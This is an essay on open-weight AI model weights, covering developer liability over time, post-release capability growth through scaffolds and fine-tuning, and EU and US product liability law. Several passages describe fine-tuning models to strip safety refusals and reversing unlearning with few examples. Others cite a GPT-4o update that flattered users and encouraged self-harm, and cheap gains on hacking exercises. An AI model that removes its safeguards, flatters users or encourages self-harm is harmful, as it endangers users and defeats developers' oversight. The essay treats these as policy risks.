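# How long developers should be responsible for released AI model weights whose capabilities keep growing

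## Released weights and the kinds of responsibility

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model responds to input. Training sets their values. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and, with some skill, change it. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download. A model published this way is called an open-weight model, even if the company withholds other parts, such as the training data or code.

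Neither law nor AI policy has settled how long the original developer, the organisation that trained the model and published its weights, should be responsible for what people later do with it. People can get more out of the model over time even though the published file never changes, because better software around the model, or a little further training, can bring out abilities that nobody could bring out at release.

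### What a developer gives up by publishing

When a company serves a model over the internet, every request goes to the company's computers. The company can log requests, turn customers away and put filters in front of the model. It can also replace the model overnight for every user, whether or not they want the new version.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault had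 turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using or passing on copies they already had.

Most obviously, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall them. It also can't choose who uses the model or see how they use it, since no requests reach its servers. A corrected version reaches only people who decide to download it, and someone who prefers the flawed version has no reason to. The developer still has a few weak forms of control. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner.

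Safeguards are little more effective than recall. Anyone running the model can switch off an external filter. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove, and the usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of chosen examples. Some developers use "unlearning" techniques to suppress harmful knowledge and make a model resist such changes, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed these techniques with fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

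On present evidence, the most effective safeguards are those applied before a model's weights are released. The UK AI Security Institute, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data can protect a model against hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. Developers therefore have most of their influence in the months before release, while the harm may come years later and through modifiers, meaning anyone who changes the weights or builds a system around them. An open-weight model may pass through several modifiers in several countries before it hurts someone, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable, as Casper and colleagues point out.

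### Liability, regulatory duties and moral responsibility

Liability is an obligation to pay for harm that has happened. It arises mainly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Regulatory duties require a developer to test a model, document its risks, warn users, and report incidents, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Moral responsibility concerns blame and what a developer owes people regardless of what any statute requires.

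A developer can have one kind of responsibility without the others. It can complete every required test and still owe compensation, or be fined for skipping a required report even if nobody was injured. Once a legal deadline has passed, it may owe nothing in court but still deserve blame. A claim that responsibility "ends after ten years" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind.

The bills now before the US Congress combine the two legal kinds of responsibility, regulatory duties and liability. The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from the developers of the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. The discussion draft that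 followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The European Union has gone further with duties than with liability. It has its AI Act, but the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation to replace it.

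In a commentary on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the Institute for Law & AI gave a reason to have liability even when safety duties are strict. A rule that requires a safety plan gives a company reason to focus on what it must do to keep the attorney general from proving the plan inadequate, whereas a company that will have to pay for a catastrophe regardless has reason to work out what would make the system safe. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the company expects to still be liable when the catastrophe happens. For weights that stay in circulation indefinitely, that depends on how long liability lasts.

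Four terms from tort law recur in what follows.

**Negligence** is harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable when a failure to exercise reasonable care is a proximate cause of harm. It is unclear what reasonable care means for published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standards. A US court could find a practice unreasonable even if it were common in the industry.

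**Strict liability** is liability without any need to prove carelessness. The defendant pays even if it did everything a careful developer would have done.

A **defect** is a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes it less safe than the law requires. Much product liability law is strict, meaning that the injured person must prove a defect but need not prove carelessness.

**Causation** requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to recognize. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause.

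The most far-reaching proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. No legislature has passed it. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, for instance a hundred deaths or more than a billion dollars of property damage within twelve months. Claimants would not have to prove a defect, a requirement that the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls "a significant hurdle" in its summary of the bill. Liability would extend to the whole "chain of development", including the developer of a base model that another developer later modified.

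The bill still requires causation. It excludes anyone whose contribution was so remote in time or function that no reasonable factfinder could treat it as a proximate cause. For published weights, it also covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, and only within five years of release. Time can therefore end a developer's liability in two ways, either because the five years have passed or because the developer's contribution is judged too remote from the harm.

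Losing control of a model's weights is a strong reason to exempt a developer from some regulatory duties. For example, no developer could comply with an order to recall every copy of a published model. But the developer can still compensate people for harm caused by the model, and it chose to publish knowing that it could not retrieve the weights. Loss of control therefore does not rule out a duty to compensate, though showing that the developer should pay needs a further argument.

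### The dispute over open weights in 2026

For years this question had little practical importance because published models trailed well behind the best ones, but the gap is now much smaller. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at less than a year. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Because the earlier figure covers capabilities generally and the later one covers only hacking and related skills, the two alone do not show how fast the gap is closing. Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese.

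On 24 July 2026 a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft urged policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026), responding to talk of US restrictions on Chinese models. Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories to the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that many outside reviewers will find faults a closed developer might miss. They also concede the central difficulty, which is that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

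The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Liability would fit that description fairly well because it applies only after harm has occurred, but the signatories did not say who should pay.

OpenAI and Google signed some days late. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign, though it says it opposes a ban. Masnick (2026), a sharp critic of the company's position, thinks the conditions Anthropic would attach make that assurance empty.

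Proposals to restrict open weights mostly aim at the moment of release or at the companies that host the files. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues for outlawing open-weight models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through sites like Hugging Face and the large cloud providers. This would not erase existing copies, but it would put the models out of reach for most ordinary businesses. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can work only at particular chokepoints, because developers lose control on publication. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, one of them by requiring approval before any release. For open weights, such a power would be effective mainly before publication, because afterwards there are copies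 on thousands of hard drives.

Regulation of open weights faces some resistance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open weights, which would give legal protection to developers who meet set conditions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. The executive branch has so far been fairly lenient. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that US companies' open-weight models were exempt from the government's voluntary safety review. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that as of October the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese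 open-weight models either.

Nearly all of this concerns whether a developer may publish model weights, and little of it addresses what the developer owes years later.

### Two opposing trends, and a test case

A developer permanently loses control of a model's weights on the day it releases them. Two other things change gradually after release, and they support different answers to how long the developer should be responsible.

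Released weights can become more capable as people find ways to get more out of them. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in 2024 that people with access to a model's weights could remove its safety features and augment it into a more dangerous system. This favours a long period of responsibility, because if the augmentation takes several years, a short period may end before the danger arrives.

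The other trend is that newer models overtake the old one. A decade after release, someone intent on harm will probably have better tools and may be using the old model only out of habit or convenience. Holding its developer responsible then does less to prevent harm and starts to look arbitrary, which favours an end date. Nobody knows on the day of release how quickly either trend will proceed, so any fixed number of years is partly a guess about both.

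We can compare the answers using a hypothetical model, M. Before publishing M, the developer runs a dangerous-capability test, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computer networks. The test has a concern line, the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Every date, score and interval in the table is invented.

| Date (invented) | Event (scores invented) | Time since release (invented) |
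| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January 2027 | The developer publishes M, which succeeds on 12 percent of the test. The concern line is 50 percent. | None |
| 2030 | A stranger builds a scaffold for M and fine-tunes it lightly. The result succeeds on 55 percent. | About three to four years |
| June 2031 | Someone uses the modified M to cause harm A. | About four years and five months |
| March 2038 | Someone uses the modified M to cause harm B. | About eleven years and two months |

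A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and checks. The stranger has no connection with the developer and did not ask permission, which the release made unnecessary.

On the day of release, M was 38 points below the concern line (this figure, like the others, is invented), and the developer could truthfully say so. By June 2031, the same statement would have misled anyone asking about M as people were then using it, although the developer had not changed the weights. The case leaves open whether other models could have done the same damage in 2031 or 2038, and whether M would have scored above 12 percent with more thorough testing in January 2027.

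## How a model's capabilities grow after its weights are released

Real models have made jumps as large as M's fictional one from 12 to 55 percent. When Alibaba's Qwen team released the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2024, it solved about 6 percent of a standard set of programming problems. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, further training by other people had brought copies of the model to 61 percent by February 2026.

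Some models have gained much less. How much more a model can gain depends on how thoroughly the developer worked on it before release, and on whether the people improving it can train its weights or only build software around it. With an open-weight model, they can do both.

### Five kinds of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its main training, the long and expensive run in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning. People often combine several of them.

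Tools help with tasks that language models do badly on their own, such as arithmetic. Researchers created Toolformer by fine-tuning a small model to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other programs while it wrote an answer. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on questions about facts, maths and dates. It got no better at translation, even though it could call a translation system.

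Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. Showing the model a few solved examples often helps, and so does getting it to reason step by step. On some maths problems, a version of Google's PaLM model with step-by-step prompting did better than a version almost nine times its size without it. Prompting needs no training, so a new prompting technique works on every existing copy of the weights as soon as someone thinks of it.

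A scaffold lets a model work through a long task instead of answering once. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness, another word for a scaffold. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and shows the model the result. A scaffold can make new tasks possible. Davidson and colleagues cite one that connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, so the system could take a request such as "synthesize ibuprofen", work out a procedure and write the code to run it.

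Choosing among answers helps because a model may get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The user generates many answers and picks one by majority vote or with a verifier, a second model that estimates how likely each answer is to be correct.

Fine-tuning on better data can improve a released model by changing its weights. In one experiment, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the ones that worked. In another, a small model learned from detailed explanations written by a larger model. This second technique matters for old weights because the larger model can be one developed after the small one was released.

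### Compute-equivalent gain

A twelve-point gain on a maths test and a twelve-point gain on a coding test may be very different improvements. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the amount of extra training compute that would have produced it.

Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and p* with an enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain of the enhancement is C′/C, where C′ is the compute needed to train a model of the same family that scores p* without the enhancement.

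In an invented example, an enhancement adds 12 points and each doubling of training compute adds 4. Matching the enhancement takes three doublings, so the gain, C′/C, is 2³ = 8.

The size of the gain depends on the test as much as on the enhancement. If each doubling of training compute added only 2 points, the same 12-point improvement would take six doublings and count as a gain of 64. A huge figure can therefore mean either that the enhancement is very good or that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from training GPT-3 to follow instructions at more than 3,900 on tests of instruction-following. The same training gave no gain on many other language tests.

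The table gives one example of each kind of enhancement from the survey. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the usual method was to find a larger, unenhanced model that the enhanced model could beat.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
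| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolds | An agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among answers | A verifier picks from 100 candidates | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better fine-tuning data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

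Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. The research group Epoch AI, which took part in the work, puts the typical gain between 5 and 30 in a summary with the same title.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other people's published results, in which the systems compared sometimes differed in more than the enhancement. They did not claim high confidence in any single estimate. When they redid the figures for step-by-step prompting with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

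The benchmarks were also narrow. Giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic, but more training compute improves nearly all its abilities. A model with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on arithmetic is therefore not as capable overall as a model trained with 20 times the compute.

Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Guo and colleagues describe a shift towards training models directly to plan, use tools and check their work. If a developer does this before release, nobody else can get the same gain afterwards.

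### How much the developer leaves for others

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game or answering a hard question using a browser.

With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks before post-training. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent with the same scaffold. METR, working outside OpenAI, then tried to improve that version by adding tools, rewriting the prompts, and training a second model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. The modified version succeeded on 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant because each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points.

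METR also tried two popular scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than its own basic one.

METR tentatively concluded that competent fine-tuning by the developer achieves most of the easy gains, and that outsiders then struggle to add much. For open weights, I would trust the first claim more than the second.

 

METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and thought full access to the weights might give substantially better results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. The choice of tasks may also have skewed the comparison. METR picked some of them because agents of that generation could already partly complete them.

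The experiment still gives a reason to distinguish between releases. A developer that releases a model without post-training it leaves nearly all of the gain from post-training to others. Developers do release such models, and *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six of them. A developer that post-trains its model thoroughly before release, and tests the result, has a smaller elicitation gap, which is the difference between what its own tests got out of the model and what other people can get.

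### One set of weights over two years

The best record of growth in a single open-weight model comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects, and a model's score is the share it resolves. Many teams have built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and *SWE-Master* lists their results side by side.

The unmodified model scored 6.2 percent. Fine-tuned versions reached 20.6 percent, then 34.4 and 38.0 percent in 2025, and 61.4 percent in February 2026. When the *SWE-Master* team generated eight attempts at each problem and picked the most promising, the score rose to 70.2 percent. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), by a different team using another scaffold, reported 57.5 percent after the first of two training stages. The high scores therefore do not depend on one group's set-up.

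*Skywork-SWE* (2025) used only 96 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs for twelve hours, to train the version that scored 38.0 percent. That figure excludes the work of collecting more than 8,000 recorded programming sessions to train on, which was probably harder. Fine-tuning has had a similar effect on newer weights. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) used it to raise a later Qwen model's score from 22 to 64 percent on the same benchmark.

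There is less evidence on dangerous skills, but it suggests the same pattern. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also worked with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They used 8 GPU-hours of computing to improve its performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline. A 40 percent relative gain would raise a score of 50 to 70. The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended systems. But it shows that a meaningful improvement can take about as much computing as one high-end chip does in a night.

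None of this is a proper long-term study. The SWE-bench scores cover less than two years and come from different teams, each trying to beat the last on a benchmark that the whole field trains for. The low starting point also makes the later results look more impressive, because a model that has never learned to work inside a scaffold may fail for trivial reasons.

A better study would take one published model and test it every year with the best methods then available. Almost no such studies seem to exist. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tracks the best scores that post-trained open-weight models reach for a given amount of original training compute, and how those scores change from one period to the next. This is useful, but it follows a changing population of models rather than one set of weights. The paper notes a lack of large-scale studies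 over time that include post-trained models.

There is decent evidence that a model can become much more capable in the first two years after release, but almost no evidence about years three to ten. In the case of M, harm A occurs in the fifth year after release and harm B in the twelfth.

### Stronger models as scaffold builders

People have mostly written scaffolds by hand. Strong models can now write them too, which gives old weights a new way to improve.

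*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which stronger models, the builders, tried to raise the scores of a fixed weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The test had 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder got 195 sample questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on the sample, studied the mistakes and revised the scaffold. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full test.

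Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini had an average accuracy of 0.49. With the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote, it reached 0.91. The mean across all 57 runs was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold, and every run beat GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy without one.

The result matters for old weights because the builder can be a different, newer model. Weights from 2027 don't change, but the best model of 2030 can build scaffolds for them, and later so can the best model of 2035. In the experiment, better builders generally wrote better scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini gained between 0.17 and 0.22 with scaffolds it built for itself, while GPT-5.5's scaffolds added 0.39 on average. GPT-5.4-mini is not an open-weight model, but the method only requires calling the model, which anyone with a model's weights can do. If the pattern held generally, each new frontier model would increase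 what people could do with every older one.

However, much of the gain came from ordinary program code and fixed rules, not from GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, they answered 86 percent of the questions without calling the model. In another run, they answered nearly all of the questions and the score was still 0.88, so that scaffold would have done about as well without a language model.

One of the four question sets, BigToM, also had a shortcut. Many of its answers depend on whether a character saw something change, and the wording often reveals this. GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100 percent on it. The same scaffolds also raised the average on the other three sets from 0.48 to 0.83. Code handled a smaller share of the work on those sets than on BigToM, but still a large one.

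Qian and colleagues do not regard the shortcuts as cheating, since finding them is part of a builder's skill. That is fair for a test of builders, but the headline figure greatly overstates what the weaker model's weights can do.

The company Hexo Labs got a similar result with open weights. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise scaffolds for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Revising the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 percent, but the scaffold had largely turned into a conventional text classifier, a type of program much older than large language models.

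Progress then stalled, and the system switched to training the weights, which took accuracy to 70.1 percent. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because the training rewarded the model for its results on the test cases. On a second task, writing fast code for a graphics chip, scaffold changes made the code 1.14 times as fast before progress stalled. Training the weights as well made it 14 times as fast.

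Other evidence suggests that the strength of the model building the scaffold hardly matters. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models, ranging from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, revise scaffolds based on an agent's earlier attempts. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst revisers were at most 3.1 percentage points apart, and on one benchmark the smallest model produced the largest gain.

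The most likely explanation is that the builders had different amounts of freedom. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, they could write any program, including one that answered the questions itself. In the one by Lin and colleagues, they could revise prompts, stored memories and reusable instructions, but not the tools. Being better at programming gives a builder a big advantage only if it can write programs. If this is right, new frontier models will improve the performance of old weights most on tasks that code can partly take over, which are the tasks where the old weights contribute least. This doesn't settle whether the law should credit such a gain to the model or to the scaffold.

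### Where scaffolds help and where they stop

Some scaffold gains come from the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why even a simple scaffold can add real ability.

Suppose a model can tell only whether a road joins two given towns. A scaffold can query it repeatedly, keeping a list of the towns reached so far, until it finds out whether any route leads from one end of the country to the other. Each query is easy, but if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model of fixed depth can solve the whole problem for every map in a single pass, however well its developer trains it.

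Gai and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. The small open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6 percent on competition maths with a scaffold that called it 85 times. They then trained the same model on transcripts of those runs to see whether it could learn to do without the scaffold, but its single-pass score levelled off at about 36 percent. A model with more than twice as many parameters closed the remaining gap. A developer that tests its model only by asking it questions directly can therefore miss abilities that appear once someone runs it in a fairly simple loop.

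Strong models often gain less from scaffolds, because they already solve most of what a scaffold would help with. Qian and colleagues had five builders make scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. The average gain was 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.11 for Gemini-3.5-flash. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from the BigToM benchmark, and the scaffolds lowered its score in 9 of 20 comparisons.

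Very weak models can gain little as well. The table shows some of the results that Lin and colleagues obtained on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Score before scaffold revisions (%) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 |

Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but could not use the help. On another benchmark, it opened the scaffold's instructions in only 25 percent of its attempts, compared with 96 percent for Opus 4.6. When it opened them, it followed them 14 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Opus 4.6.

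Fine-tuning the same weights had a far larger effect than revising the scaffold. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* lists a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B at 52.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while scaffold revisions had brought the original model to about 8 percent. The test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points. For a weak model, the ability to train the weights, which a developer gives away when it publishes them, seems more important than any scaffold people can build around the model.

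The relationship between a model's strength and its gain from a fuller scaffold also varies between model families. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Qwen and DeepSeek models using a minimal scaffold and OpenCode, a full coding product. On repairing faults in existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank steadily as the Qwen models got stronger, from about 6 percentage points to 2.7. Among the DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the weakest, larger for the mid-range models, and almost nothing for the strongest, which scored 34.3 percent with OpenCode and 33.7 percent with the minimal scaffold.

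On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch, the trend was the opposite, and only the stronger models could use the complicated scaffold consistently. Gains from scaffolds may therefore be running out on familiar tasks but just beginning on harder ones, so a plateau on one benchmark is poor evidence that a model has stopped improving in general.

A single test with one scaffold is also poor evidence of a model's ability. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* found that strong models tend to stay strong across scaffolds, but exact scores and rankings change because different scaffolds bring out different parts of a model's ability.

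It is unclear whether scaffold gains have a ceiling. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a system that only repeats its attempts has a built-in limit, but one that rewrites its own tools or its way of dividing up a task does not. This claim is about what is possible, and actual systems can stall early, as the plateaus at Hexo Labs show. The paper also observes that AI companies mostly reassess a model after new training. A developer may never train its published weights again, and so may never reassess them.

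### Capability and running cost

Some apparent growth in a model's capabilities is a fall in its running cost, meaning that people can get the same results for less money. A model's capabilities have grown if people can get it to solve more tasks with the same amount of computing per task.

A change can make an agent cheaper to run but worsen its performance. Hu and colleagues compressed an agent's record of its earlier steps. For two strong models, this cut the input text by 54 and 77 percent, which makes the agent much cheaper to run, but scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Sometimes both cost and performance improve. The method in *SWE-Replay* (2026) lowered the cost of repeated attempts at programming problems by up to 17.4 percent and resolved more of the problems.

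Cheaper computing matters most when a user can easily recognise success. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds at some task on 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Fifty attempts may be too expensive for most people when the model is released but very cheap a few years later. Many more people can then use the model to complete the task, even though the model itself is no more capable.

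A score therefore means little without knowing how much computing the test allowed per task. If M went from 12 to 55 percent with the same computing, the modified version can do more than the original. If the later test allowed fifty times as much, anyone willing to pay for the extra computing could have had part of the increase on the day of release.

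## Whether later capability makes a release defective

Suppose someone suffers harm A in June 2031 and sues M's developer. The victim can show that M, as people were then using it, scored 55 percent on a test where 50 percent counts as dangerous. That alone would probably not win a product liability case, because courts mostly judge a product as it was when it left its maker, and M scored 12 percent when the developer released it in January 2027. The victim would have to show first that M is a product, and then that it was already defective at release.

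### Weights as a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it covered software. The European Union settled that question with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and lists software among them. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it would cover M. Models that reached the market earlier stay under a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

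The new directive does not mention model weights either. Courts use its recitals, which are introductory paragraphs, to interpret the binding articles. The recitals in the Council's text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), count AI systems as software whether a customer downloads them or uses them over a network, but exclude mere information, such as e-books, media files and source code. A developer could argue that weights are information too, since they are a long list of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it.

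This argument looks weak. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and people download weights to run them, not to read them. The directive also covers digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer, because they contain the information a machine needs to make something. But the point is not certain. The European Law Institute noted in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) that the drafters deliberately left "software" undefined, and that another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, defines it as computer code. Weights are not code in the ordinary sense, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

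Published weights avoid one difficulty that hosted chatbots raise. The directive does not cover services as such, and a chatbot on a company's servers looks partly like a service. The European Law Institute suggests distinguishing products from services by asking who uses the software, meaning who chose it, decides when to run it, supplies the input and checks the output. The person who downloads weights does all four, so on this approach M is more clearly a product than ChatGPT is.

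Even so, the directive would compensate only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes or any data used for professional purposes. If harm A were a break-in that shut down a company's network, the company would have to sue on some other ground, such as negligence.

### Free and open-source software

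The European Union's directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Open-weight developers will probably rely on this exemption, but they would have to meet both the open-source and the non-commercial conditions.

The European Union's recitals describe free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and pass on. Many open-weight developers withhold their training data or code, and some use licences that restrict what people may do with the model. It is also unclear what counts as a model's "source code". A developer that publishes everything under a permissive licence has a much better claim to the exemption than one that publishes only the weights and forbids certain uses.

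The non-commercial condition is harder for companies to meet. Giving the model away does not satisfy it, because the directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Under the recitals, putting software on an open repository does not count as placing it on the market unless the supplier does so in the course of a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive does not normally cover supply by nonprofit organisations.

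A company that publishes M for free and also sells access to a hosted version earns nothing from the download itself. It could argue that the exemption exists to protect this kind of contribution to research. But the free copy also advertises the paid service, and the recitals treat products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. Courts seem more likely to treat the release as commercial, in which case the exemption would protect universities and nonprofit labs but few of the largest developers. No court has ruled on this yet, because the directive does not apply until 9 December 2026.

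Where the exemption does apply, a manufacturer that builds the exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, and the original developer is not. But a stranger with no known business made the modified version of M. If M were exempt and the stranger were not acting commercially, the victim would have no claim under the directive against the original developer or the stranger, though national negligence rules would still apply.

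### The unsettled US position

In the United States, the leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character Technologies argued that software cannot be a product under strict liability law.

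In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The ruling allowed the case to continue and decided little else. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties then agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects many more such cases and thinks the settlements leave open whether a chatbot is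 a product or a service.

Other cases support the same conclusion as *Garcia*, though none concerns published weights. The European Law Institute reports that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts are extending their analysis of social media design to AI systems. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If passed, the AI LEAD Act would settle the question by statute. It would let victims sue over design defects and missing warnings, among other grounds, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

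*Garcia* only modestly helps someone suing the original developer of an open-weight model. Weights come without an app, so they lack many of the design choices that plaintiffs challenge in such cases, including how the interface treats children. That leaves the plaintiff to challenge what the model can do, and the developer would argue that its output is information or expression. That defence seems weaker for a model that carries out an attack on a network than for one that describes how to carry it out.

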